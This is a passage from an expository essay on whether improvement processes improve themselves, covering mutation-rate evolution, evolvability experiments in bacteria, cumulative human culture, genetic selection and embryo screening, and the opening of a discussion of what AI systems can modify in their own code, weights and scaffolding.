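If most mutations that matter are harmful, selection should keep lowering the mutation rate until copying is as accurate as physics allows. The geneticist Michael Lynch's *drift-barrier hypothesis* is that *genetic drift*, random change in how common an allele is, may stop this process earlier. Drift matters more in small populations. Selection cannot act reliably on fitness differences much smaller than 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised population in which drift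 would have the same effect. Once DNA repair is so good that a further improvement would raise fitness by less than this, selection can no longer reliably lower the mutation rate.

Sexual reproduction makes the barrier harder to pass, because recombination soon separates a mutator allele from the harmful mutations it causes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites Lynch's estimate that selection against such an allele in a sexual species is only about as strong as the harm from one generation's extra mutations.

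The hypothesis predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations, and the broad pattern fits. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, rates differ by two to three orders of magnitude between single-celled eukaryotes, which have huge effective populations, and vertebrates, which have much smaller ones. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life*, found the same relationship for insertions and deletions in 14 species. It is less clear that the hypothesis explains differences among vertebrates, whose effective population sizes are more alike. Cats and tigers may have kept similar mutation rates for 12 million years partly because the barrier hardly changed.

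*The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* challenges the drift-barrier hypothesis by estimating where the barrier should be. Both rate columns below give mutations per generation in the part of the genome where selection can act on them.

| Species | Estimated drift barrier | Observed rate | Observed rate divided by barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | about 2,100 |
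| Baker's yeast | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 0.0015 | 0.19 | about 130 |
| Thale cress (a plant) | 0.0038 | 0.29 | about 76 |

The estimates vary with the parameters assumed, but gaps this large are hard to explain by drift alone. The paper takes them as evidence that selection keeps mutation rates above the barrier. Selection could do this without favoring evolvability, because accurate repair may use energy, and a cell that uses less energy on repair can grow faster. On either view, evolution partly determines the mutation rate, but we have no reason to think that the rate settles at the value that makes adaptation fastest.

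### Sex and the competition between good mutations

In a population without sex, beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals compete. If one bacterium gets better at taking up sugar and another gets better at tolerating acid, their descendants cannot combine the two mutations. One line can have both only if the other's mutation also occurs in it, and it may die out before that happens. Recombination can put both mutations into the same genome.

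In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai compared sexual and asexual populations of yeast and found that sex sped up adaptation in two ways. It brought beneficial mutations together, and it separated them from harmful mutations that would otherwise have spread with them. The benefit can depend on the mutation rate. In *E. coli* that could exchange genes through a plasmid (a small, separate piece of DNA), recombination sped up adaptation about three times as much at a high mutation rate, where more beneficial mutations competed, as at a lower one.

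A single mutation can change the rates of both mutation and recombination. Vulić, Lenski and Radman (1999) point out in *Mutation, recombination, and incipient speciation of bacteria in the laboratory* that defects in the repair system that includes *mutL* increase both.

Sex helps selection make better use of the mutations that arise, but it also makes it harder for selection to improve its own workings. A mutator spreads because it stays linked to the beneficial mutations it causes, and recombination separates them. Wagner and Altenberg extend the point to any allele that makes improvements elsewhere in the genome more likely. Such an allele can hitchhike on those improvements without any selection between groups, but this works well only without recombination.

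### The map from genes to traits

The share of mutations that are improvements depends on the *genotype-phenotype map*, which is how differences in genes translate into differences in traits. Wagner and Altenberg open with a 1995 experiment in which Halder and colleagues switched on a single fruit-fly gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong parts of the body. Extra eyes grew on wings, legs and antennae. They had corneas and pigment and responded to light. One genetic change had produced a whole eye in a new place, with the relationships among its parts intact.

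*Modularity* means that each gene mostly affects traits that work together. If every gene affected everything, a mutation that improved the eyes would probably damage the legs, so modularity should increase the share of mutations that help. Wagner and Altenberg thought that much of modularity had evolved as genes lost their effects on unrelated traits, though they were unsure how selection had brought about that loss.

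A simulation of 200 individuals and 100 genes illustrates one way selection could change the map from genes to traits. Selection pushed one trait steadily in one direction and held another in place, and new mutations gradually came to have larger effects on the changing trait. This took about 4,000 generations, during which the trait moved by about 14 standard deviations, so the map changed much more slowly than the trait. The same work also suggests that genomes tend to keep new genes that affect traits still under pressure to change without disturbing settled functions. Some parts of the map hardly change, such as the genetic code, which *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein* describes as in place since life's early days.

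A smaller change in how mutations affect one another can still decide which lineage wins. In 2011 Robert Woods and colleagues revived frozen bacteria from an early stage of one LTEE population. The bacteria whose descendants later took over were less fit at the time than those whose descendants died out. When the researchers let both kinds evolve again, the eventual winners tended to overtake the others, because the losing line carried a mutation that removed the benefit of a later one. Evolvability mattered more than current fitness in this case, but we can't conclude from one case that selection regularly makes genomes more evolvable, since a less evolvable lineage with a large enough lead could have won before its rival caught up.

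### Selecting bacteria for their ability to evolve

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) directly tested whether selection can build evolvability. In a three-year experiment, they made the survival of bacterial lineages depend on the lineages' ability to evolve.

The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which takes two forms in an unshaken vial of broth. The CEL+ form makes large amounts of cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, while the CEL– form makes no cellulose. Each form creates conditions that favour the other. CEL+ mats give CEL– mutants somewhere to live, and CEL– cells use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours CEL+ mutants that can grow at the surface.

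Barnett and colleagues started each vial with one form, giving CEL+ cells six days to produce CEL– mutants and CEL– cells three days to produce CEL+ mutants. They then spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for a colony of the required form. If they found one, they started the next vial from that single colony, and the lineage had to evolve back. If they found none, the lineage was extinct, and a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced it. They ran four populations of eight lineages each. Selection within a vial favoured the cells that grew best, but over many vials it favoured lineages whose descendants could switch reliably.

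One of the four populations died out at the 48th switch. Two evolved broken repair genes, and their mutation rates across the genome rose about 300-fold and 350-fold. In the fourth, the genome-wide rate stayed the same, but one short stretch of DNA became extremely prone to mutate. The researchers followed this population for 80 rounds of switching and identified 548 mutations in 84 genes. One gene, *pflu0185*, accounted for 306 of 520 successful switches. Its protein breaks down a signal that turns on cellulose production, so a cell with a working copy can be CEL–, and a cell whose copy breaks becomes CEL+.

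The mutable stretch arose in several steps:

1. The lineage that eventually took over accumulated 24 mutations in or just before *pflu0185*, which alternately weakened and restored its effect. Some of the restoring mutations made cells transcribe the gene more often, which made up for a damaged protein. Transcription ended up 30 times as high as in the ancestor.
2. Transcription makes DNA more likely to mutate. The rate at which the gene gained or lost letters tripled.
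3. The gene contains the letters GGTGCCC, followed by another GGTG. The copying machinery can slip between the two GGTGs and copy the seven letters twice. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene, and the cell becomes CEL+.
4. Two copies side by side make another slip much more likely. Losing the extra copy restores the gene. Gaining two more also restores it, because 21 extra letters are a multiple of three.

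One extra copy raised the rate another 150-fold, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times the ancestor's. Lineages that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as lineages that had switched through some other mutation. As changes in the repeat became common, extinctions fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

In a follow-up experiment, Barnett and colleagues founded 32 lineages from bacteria with one extra copy. They made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made their first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed to make the second. The lineages that lasted had switched by gaining copies. After ten switches, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

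The mutable stretch also helped with other adaptations. When CEL+ bacteria became CEL– through a change in the repeat, 21% of the switches came with at least one other mutation, compared with 6% of switches that happened in other ways. Some of these extra mutations were beneficial, and two in one lineage together raised the fitness of its CEL+ form by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt to other features of the vial.

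The researchers call their selection regime "contrived". They decided which lineages died, replaced them with survivors, and repeated the same two challenges throughout. Their founding bacteria came from a similar earlier experiment and already carried about nine mutations each. Only one of four populations evolved the local mechanism. The experiment therefore shows that selection among lineages can build such a mechanism, but it does not estimate how often this happens in the wild.

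A plausible natural counterpart is found in disease-causing bacteria, which have *contingency loci*, mutation-prone repeats in genes that govern how they interact with their surroundings. A host's immune system could select in much the same way, since it kills lineages that fail to change, and only a few cells may survive each time. This evolvability is narrow, however. A repeat that switches cellulose production on and off makes a familiar change easier but would not by itself help with an unfamiliar one. Barnett and colleagues argue that many such loci together could produce new combinations of traits, which might also help in new environments.

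### Whether selection can favour evolvability

The main objection to the idea that selection favours evolvability is that selection acts on an allele's present effects, not on its usefulness a thousand generations later. An allele that makes later improvements more likely may disappear by chance before any of them happen, and if it reduces fitness in the meantime, selection will tend to remove it. Selection among lineages is also usually much weaker than selection among individuals. On this view, evolvability is a by-product of features that evolved for other reasons.

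The reason for high mutation rates under stress is disputed. *Interplay between Pleiotropy and Secondary Selection Determines Rise and Fall of Mutators* describes one account in which they are a by-product of the costs of error correction or of mechanisms that respond to stress. On the rival account, *second-order selection*, mutators (organisms with high mutation rates) spread because of the beneficial mutations they produce. The by-product explanation fits some protein experiments well. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* reports an experiment in which researchers kept a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then began to select for a new colour. The strongly selected proteins folded more reliably, so they tolerated mutations better and reached the new colour sooner. Selection for the protein's existing function had also made it more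 evolvable.

Even without foresight, selection among lineages can favour those that adapt readily if the same challenge keeps returning. Lineages that cannot meet it die out and are replaced by lineages that can. Barnett, in *Evolving evolvability via lineage selection*, describes evolution as "a game where the object is to keep playing". Selection of this kind requires lineages that differ in how readily they adapt and that last long enough for the difference to matter. Recombination between them would weaken the effect.

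The bacterial experiment answers part of the objection. Each mutation that increased the transcription of *pflu0185* spread because it produced the required form straight away, so its spread did not depend on a later benefit. At first, its effect on the later mutation rate was a by-product. Once lineages differed in how easily they could switch, selection could act on that difference, and under the stricter regime it favoured longer and longer repeats. *Synthetic Approaches* presents the experiment as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The experiment supports that conclusion for this stretch of DNA, but it tells us little about evolvability in general.

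Hitchhiking mutators fall between by-products and mechanisms favored by selection among lineages. They spread because of beneficial mutations they caused, so they are not pure by-products. But those mutations have already happened, and the mutators may have little value once the population is well adapted. The distinction matters for self-improvement because by-products have no particular tendency to accumulate, while selection among lineages can keep improving the same mechanism, at least while the challenge continues.

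### Whether "roughly constant" survives

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* describes Yudkowsky's three exceptions as simple design ideas that a programmer might have in ten minutes. Cells bundle genes together, DNA keeps stored information apart from the machinery that uses it, and sexual recombination shuffles groups of genes. The paper suggests that such inventions come about once in a hundred million years. The evolution of animals from single cells was a comparable change, because cells that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that selection could act on as a whole.

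Smaller changes to the improver are much more common. Half of Lenski's populations became mutators within 50,000 generations, and some bacteria have done so in under a hundred. Organisms can also change the selection pressures they face, as the CEL– bacteria did when they used up the oxygen in their vials. The map from genes to traits changes too, though probably more slowly. The rule that heritable differences in reproduction change the next generation has stayed the same, but the parts that carry it out have changed, even within what Yudkowsky would call a single epoch.

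His claim is easier to defend if it means that the improver shows no sustained upward trend between the rare large changes. A higher mutation rate speeds adaptation only up to a point, and the rate tends to fall once the large gains have been made. In theory, mutators can hitchhike one after another in an asexual population that keeps adapting strongly, but so far only a few experiments support this.

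The repeat in *pflu0185* fits Yudkowsky's definition of strong self-improvement surprisingly well. It is part of the genome, which is the store, and it directly increases the supply of useful variation, which is part of the improver. Its growth could even have accelerated by itself, because each added copy makes further copies more likely. Yet in the main experiment, every lineage that gained copies eventually went back to one. The populations were so large, and had so much time, that a lineage rarely needed the highest mutation rates to survive. Longer repeats lasted only after the experimenters shrank the populations and shortened the deadlines.

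## How culture changes the way people learn and discover

Yudkowsky's other main example of weak self-improvement is human culture, which he describes as growing while the brains behind it stay the same. One test of this is to see how far people can improve a technology without getting better at improving things. Another is to look for changes that culture has made to learning, research and the brain itself.

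### Faster wheels without better understanding

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that build up over generations as people learn from one another. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes a "ratchet effect", in which each generation builds on what earlier ones devised. This can produce things that nobody could have invented alone, such as a kayak.

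In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people have to understand a technology to improve it. They gave French university students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each spoke. The wheel rolled down a one-metre sloping track, and each student had five attempts to make it reach the bottom faster. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their results, and each student's pay depended partly on how well the next one did.

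Only two properties affect the wheel's speed. It spins up faster if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is in the right place. After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The first students in the chains finished with an average speed of 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the track. The fifth finished with 145.7 metres per hour, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers. Understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of ten for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

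In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. Of the 56 who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one that covered a single property and 18 received something irrelevant. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without written theories. Students who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

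In this experiment, the wheel designs improved without the students getting better at improving them. This is simpler than weak self-improvement, which also requires each gain to make the next one easier. A good wheel gave the next student a better starting point but left less room for improvement. The written theories were about how to search, so they could have made students better at improving wheels, but they mostly just changed which designs students tried.

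However, the students favoured settings that give a wheel good acceleration, so their intuitions about moving objects partly guided their search. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a continuing disagreement between researchers who think social learning can produce complex technology without causal understanding and others who think technical reasoning is essential. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second study with the same kind of experiment, in which understanding did help people improve the wheel.

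Understanding probably matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses people who prepare manioc, a root crop, by following traditional steps without knowing their purpose. The method works as long as the situation stays the same. If someone has to use different materials, it helps to know which steps matter and why. The experiment could not show this benefit because the wheel and the track never changed.

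How people pass on knowledge also affects how much of it they accumulate. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, laboratory groups are more likely to build on earlier work when they can teach or use language, and when they are larger or partially connected. If culture can change how people teach, it can change part of the process that improves it.

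### Stone tools and the start of accumulation

Human ancestors made stone tools long before the first clear evidence of accumulation. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flaked tools, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill.

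Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, measured how complicated stone tools were to make. They compared the manufacturing sequences with a baseline of what toolmakers could achieve without cumulative culture, estimated from other primates' tools and stone-toolmaking experiments. Tools became significantly more complex than this baseline only after about 600,000 years ago, in the Middle Pleistocene. Hearths and stone blades fixed to handles also appear in that period, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024).

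The method could miss earlier accumulation in simple tools, or in wood and other materials that rot. But if the date is roughly right, toolmaking continued for about two and a half million years without much accumulation. The stone tools don't show whether what then changed was the brain, the size of groups or the way people taught one another.

### Whether people learn how to learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that much of the change was cultural. Most researchers agree that culture supplies people's beliefs and techniques. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019), she claims that it also builds many of the mental mechanisms that process them, which she calls *cognitive gadgets*. These include imitation, language and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. Her clearest example is reading, which depends on specialised mechanisms in the brain even though writing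 is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for genes for reading to have evolved.

Imitation is a less obvious case. To copy a dance step, a child has to turn the sight of someone else's leg moving into a movement of her own, although seeing a step is quite different from making one. Nativists, who hold that people inherit specialised mental mechanisms genetically, have proposed that an inborn mechanism does this. Heyes proposes that children learn to do it by association, through repeatedly making a movement and seeing it at the same time. This happens when they look in a mirror, move in time with others or have an adult copy their expressions. Many of these experiences come from cultural practices, so if Heyes is right, a culture that provides more of them would produce better imitators.

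Birch and Heyes (2021), in *The cultural evolution of cultural evolution*, suggest how such mechanisms could have arisen:

1. Early hominins could already learn from one another, as many animals can.
2. Useful skills spread from parents to offspring because families that had them left more children.
3. This process shaped what learners paid attention to.
4. People later developed explicit rules about whom to copy and what to copy from them.
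5. Those rules made copying accurate enough for knowledge to accumulate quickly, and led to gadgets such as imitation.

Birch and Heyes call this the *self-assembly hypothesis*. They point out that it fits the evidence that early stone tools did not depend on fast cumulative culture. A late genetic change would fit that evidence too, so the archaeology is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

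Heyes accepts that genes contribute a "starter kit". Newborns turn towards patterns that resemble faces and prefer speech to similar artificial sounds. People are also more tolerant of one another than other primates are, and have greater capacities for general learning and self-control. The disagreement is over whether genes also specify mechanisms for particular tasks.

The neuroscientists Iannetti and Vallortigara accuse Heyes of using evidence selectively and dismissing innate instincts too quickly. Better evidence about newborns could help, because a baby who imitates within hours of birth has had little time to learn how. Brown's *Is cultural evolution always fast?* cites a meta-analysis that found no clear evidence of imitation in newborns but could not rule out problems with the methods. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, still treats the origin of imitation and language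 as an open debate.

Scott-Phillips (2022) takes a view between the two in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*. He argues that people evolved minds for dealing with one another in small groups, and that culture spreads as a consequence. He compares this to disease, which spreads because people live close together, although human bodies did not evolve to transmit it. On this view, genes provide the capacity for communication, but that capacity did not evolve to accumulate knowledge.

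If Heyes is right, culture was changing the learning abilities that improve it long before anyone could write. That would make culture strongly self-improving under Yudkowsky's 2002 definition, although general-purpose learning would still rest on a genetic base that culture did not produce. Gadgets might also be slow to improve. Brown contrasts them with a bow, whose maker can examine and alter one part at a time. People have much less insight into how imitation works, and changing it could disrupt other abilities that depend on it. Brown therefore expects gadgets to evolve at a pace closer to that of genetic traits.

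### What learning to read does to the brain

Reading is the best case for studying how culture changes the brain, because some adults never learn and others learn late. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 people from Portugal and Brazil. Ten could not read, 22 had missed school but learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. Including people who learned as adults let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of school.

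The largest visual change was in the *visual word form area*, a region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere. It responded more strongly to written words in better readers, and it came to respond more to writing than to other things people see. Written sentences also activated the network that processes spoken language. When better readers heard speech, they had more activity in a region that processes its sounds. Literacy also affected the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex.

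Most of these changes also appeared in people who learned to read as adults. Those adults read less fluently, and the Brazilians among them used a wider network on both sides of the brain than fluent readers did.

Some of the cortex that responds to writing had other uses before people learned to read. In the visual word form area, readers responded slightly less to faces than non-readers from similar backgrounds did. Dehaene and colleagues describe this competition between writing and faces as modest. The strongest responses to faces stayed the same but spread less into the surrounding cortex.

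The study compared different people at one time, included only ten who could not read, and did not test whether literacy makes anyone better at solving new problems. Iannetti and Vallortigara object to Heyes's use of such scans because activity in a brain region does not by itself establish which mental mechanism is at work. The scans do show that culture alters the brain's organisation and not just the facts it stores. They do not affect Yudkowsky's narrower claim about constant adaptation algorithms, since neurons presumably change their connections by the same rules in readers and non-readers.

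### Writing, notation and experiment

Writing can preserve knowledge for centuries and carry it to people the author never met. It also makes errors easier to find, because readers can compare a claim with the original instead of relying on a chain of retellings.

Mathematical notation also changes how people produce new ideas. Long multiplication turns a hard problem into a series of easy ones, and algebra lets people rearrange an equation without keeping the whole problem in mind. Written proofs change how people test ideas, since other mathematicians can check each step even if they could not have thought of the proof.

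Experiments also change how people test ideas. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Lind identified the right treatment through this comparison, although he knew nothing about vitamin C and later recommended a boiled concentrate of the juice that had lost much of it. His choice relied partly on a procedure that someone with no special insight could repeat.

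Lind still had to use his own brain to think of treatments to try and to understand the result. The controlled trial was at least an improvement to the test. Baum, who thought most human intelligence came from language, would presumably also count it as an improvement to the improver, like the axiomatic method.

Even when a test improves, people may not act on its results. The Royal Navy, for example, did not issue lemon juice generally until 1795. Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, helps by giving readers a reason to take a result seriously. But reviewers can reject good work or approve bad work, and they judge new ideas partly by what they have learned from the existing literature, which can help or hinder discovery.

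### Engelbart's attempt to improve improvement

The engineer Douglas Engelbart tried to make this kind of feedback deliberate. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, he treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as one system that people could redesign. His group at the Stanford Research Institute built a computer system for writing, organising and sharing documents, and used it to develop later versions. Their 1968 demonstration of the system included a mouse, linked text and shared editing at a distance.

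Engelbart later divided an organisation's work into three activities. Activity A is its ordinary work, such as designing aircraft. Activity B improves how it does A, for example by introducing better design software. Activity C improves how it does B, perhaps by finding better ways to choose and test new software. He called this strategy *bootstrapping*, and expected gains in C to help every later round of B.

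The mouse and linked text spread around the world, but Engelbart's group did not pull steadily further ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson had raised the case as an example of tools that help to make better tools, and Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the feedback was too weak. In his account, most thinking happens in processes that people cannot observe or adjust, and Engelbart's tools improved only the visible part. The tools also could not make other people as good at inventing tools as Engelbart was.

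A standard formula for the effect of speeding up part of a task makes the argument more precise. If tools make a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an inventor spends a fifth of their time writing, filing and finding documents. A system that makes this work ten times as fast makes the inventor about 1.22 times as fast overall. Even if the system cut this work to no time at all, the inventor would be only 1.25 times as fast, because the other four-fifths would take as long as before. Inventors can use the time they save to improve the system again, but each round of improvement speeds them up by less.

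This explanation fits the mouse better than it fits mathematics, because the formula assumes that p stays fixed and that the job is the same before and after. People can use new methods to do parts of the work that once required unaided thought, and some methods let them solve problems that nobody could previously solve at any speed. Engelbart's results are evidence that one set of tools produced weak feedback, but they do not establish that every cultural improvement to research must do so.

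### Accumulation that does not stop

Accumulation does not set human culture apart, because it also occurs in other animals. Humpback whale songs become more complex over time and spread between groups, as ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports, and chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years or more. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents influence offspring: *epigenetic inheritance*, which passes on changes in how genes are used without altering their sequence, and parental effects, such as the influence of a mother's condition on her young. They concluded that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to humans.

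They then considered seven other possible explanations for the success of human culture, including the ways people inherit it and their ability to vary it deliberately. They picked out *open-endedness*, meaning that there is no obvious limit to the kinds of things human culture can change. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, animal cultures affect a few important behaviours, such as feeding and courtship, while human cultures also cover clothing, table manners and storytelling, and keep expanding.

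An animal tradition can therefore accumulate improvements and then run out of them, as the students would have done once their wheels reached 154 metres per hour. Human culture can move on to a new problem. SciTechDaily quotes Morgan as saying that human culture "can accumulate but then it never has to stop". Its record supports the claim that it has not stopped yet, but not that it never will.

Open-endedness is also different from strong self-improvement. A culture could keep finding new subjects while learning about each in the same way. A better method of teaching whale songs would improve the process of learning while still producing only whale songs. In human culture the two can reinforce each other, because new subjects sometimes include methods of discovery. Statistics, for example, became a subject of its own and then changed how people test ideas in medicine, farming and psychology.

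### Whether the brain stayed constant

Ancient DNA now provides some evidence about the claim that culture grows on a genetically unchanged brain. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), from the geneticist David Reich's group, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years. The researchers tested whether each genetic variant's frequency moved consistently in one direction over time, beyond what migration and the relatedness of the people in the sample would predict.

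Researchers found strong evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome. Many of the variants with known effects influence immunity, and selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. New diets, larger populations and life near domestic animals are plausible reasons. If they are right, culture changed the genome indirectly, by affecting which people survived and had children.

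Akbari and colleagues also looked at *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. The score that predicts results on intelligence tests today rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago. The schooling result also appeared when they used genetic effects measured in East Asians, and more weakly when they used comparisons within families. These checks make it less likely that population mixing explains the result.

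These figures do not mean that intelligence rose by 0.74 standard deviations. If a score accounts for a fraction R² of the differences in a trait, a change of x standard deviations in the score predicts a change of only x√R² in the trait. Suppose a score explains 5% of the differences in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. The predicted change is then

0.74 × √0.05 × 15 ≈ 2.5 points

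Even this assumes that the variants had the same effects in a Bronze Age village as in a modern city, an assumption Akbari and colleagues warn against. Nobody took intelligence tests or spent years at school for most of the period, so selection must have acted on something else. The variants overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection for better health could have made the test-score variants more common. The researchers could not separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the rest, and they found no sign of selection on brain volume. They add that selection reduced the schooling score in Iceland during the past century.

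The results cover one part of the world. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) studied 7,244 people from five regions and found 31 signals of selection that met its threshold. Its sample and methods were different, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

The genes that affect the brain have probably changed somewhat in the past ten thousand years. But we have no good evidence that these changes made people better at discovery, and Yudkowsky's claim requires only that the genes stayed roughly constant. The evidence from reading and scientific method challenges his claim more seriously, because those changes are large and we know what caused them.

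### Selecting and editing embryos

Culture could change the genome more directly if parents used genetic knowledge to choose or alter their children's genes. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose *CCR5* gene he had edited when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. A natural variant of the gene protects people who inherit two copies, and Akbari and colleagues estimate that selection raised its frequency from about 2% to 8% over roughly four thousand years. He Jiankui tried to produce a similar effect in one generation, but did not reproduce the natural variant exactly. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

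Many countries, including Britain and China, prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos. In 2025 three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while American start-ups raised money for research that could lead to edited children. Intelligence would be a much harder target than HIV resistance. Akbari and colleagues had to remove hundreds of places in the genome from their analysis before the rise in the test-score predictor was no longer significant, so changing a single gene would probably do very little.

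Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos and can choose among them without any editing. By 2025, some American companies were offering to rank embryos by polygenic scores, including scores for intelligence. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Embryos from the same parents vary less than people in general, with a standard deviation about 0.71 times as large. Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos therefore raises the expected score by about 0.82 population standard deviations, slightly more than the change that Akbari and colleagues infer over ten thousand years.

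But with a score that explains 5% of the differences in IQ, the estimated gain is less than three points. The true gain could be smaller, because scores often predict differences between siblings less well than differences between unrelated people. The effect on a whole population would also depend on how many parents used the method. These numbers fit Yudkowsky's reply that the returns from genetic changes to the brain would come slowly. Even a child who became a geneticist would need about 25 years before contributing to the next round.

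## What AI systems can change in themselves

An AI system consists of files and the hardware that runs them, so it has nothing like the 25 years a person needs to grow up and train. Engineers can let a program edit any of those files, including its own code and weights. So far they have let systems edit some parts and kept others fixed, and which parts are editable varies a lot between systems.

### Genes, culture and weights

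Genewein and colleagues divide the recursive improvement of AI into three kinds, each modelled on a process that made people more capable. The first two extend their comparison with genes and culture. *Genetic* improvement changes a system's code and design, which affect how capable it could become with ideal data and enough computing power. *Memetic* improvement works through reusable data, so the next system doesn't have to repeat the effort that produced it. *Cooperative* improvement comes from division of labour. Specialised agents use fewer resources for the same work, and the savings can support more agents and narrower specialities.

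The third kind is still hard to find. In today's groups of AI agents, the specialists are often copies of one general model with different instructions, and the groups gain mostly by working in parallel. The other two kinds already exist, but they are hard to separate because code is also data. Genewein and colleagues call code "privileged" data because it describes the system itself. A prompt that tells an agent how to check its work would then count as genetic, and a proof that the agent looks up would count as memetic, although the model reads both as text.

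The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between AI training and evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he estimates that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies. If people pass on even one part in 10,000 of it, and each update is worth at least as much as one step of selection, culture accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genes. Pope thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly.

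AI developers waste much less learning than natural selection does. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and use much smaller runs to tune it. Pope therefore compares training to learning within a lifetime, and sees no untapped source of improvement that AI systems could suddenly draw on.

Pope's figures are rough, and animals do pass on some of what they learn, as whale songs and chimpanzee tools show. But he is right about an important structural difference between training, which adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour, and selection, which changes genes that affect how a brain develops and learns. He also accepts that AI systems doing AI research would create a new kind of feedback, because people have never been able to change the architecture of their own brains. This feedback is close to what Genewein and colleagues call genetic improvement.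 The two accounts are compatible if Pope's comparison applies to a single training run and theirs to changes between runs.

The weights themselves are hard to place in either account:

| | Genome | Connections in a brain | Weights of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shapes it | Mutation and selection | Experience during one life | Training on data |
| What it holds | Instructions for growing a body and brain | Skills and memories | Skills and knowledge |
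| Change during use | Very little | Constant | Usually none |
| What successors receive | A copy, often recombined | Nothing directly | An exact copy, or nothing if developers train a new model from scratch |

Weights store what a model has learned, as memory does, and they spread like a genome, since thousands of running copies can share the same set. They differ from both in that developers can copy them in minutes and often discard them all when they train a successor. The comparison with biology does not settle whether changing the weights changes the improver, so we have to look at how each system makes its changes.

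### One round of improvement

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, give a notation that covers most of these systems. A system A at round t has two parts, its models Mₜ and its scaffold Hₜ, which includes tools, context, memory, skills and code. One round of improvement is

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

P proposes a changed version of the system, F tests it, and R decides what to keep.

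P takes the current system as its input, so a better system can propose better changes even if P stays the same. For example, if P is the instruction "ask the model to rewrite its notes", a better model will probably write better notes. As with the mathematician who learns induction, we need to know how much the fixed part and the changing part each contribute.

### Context and memory

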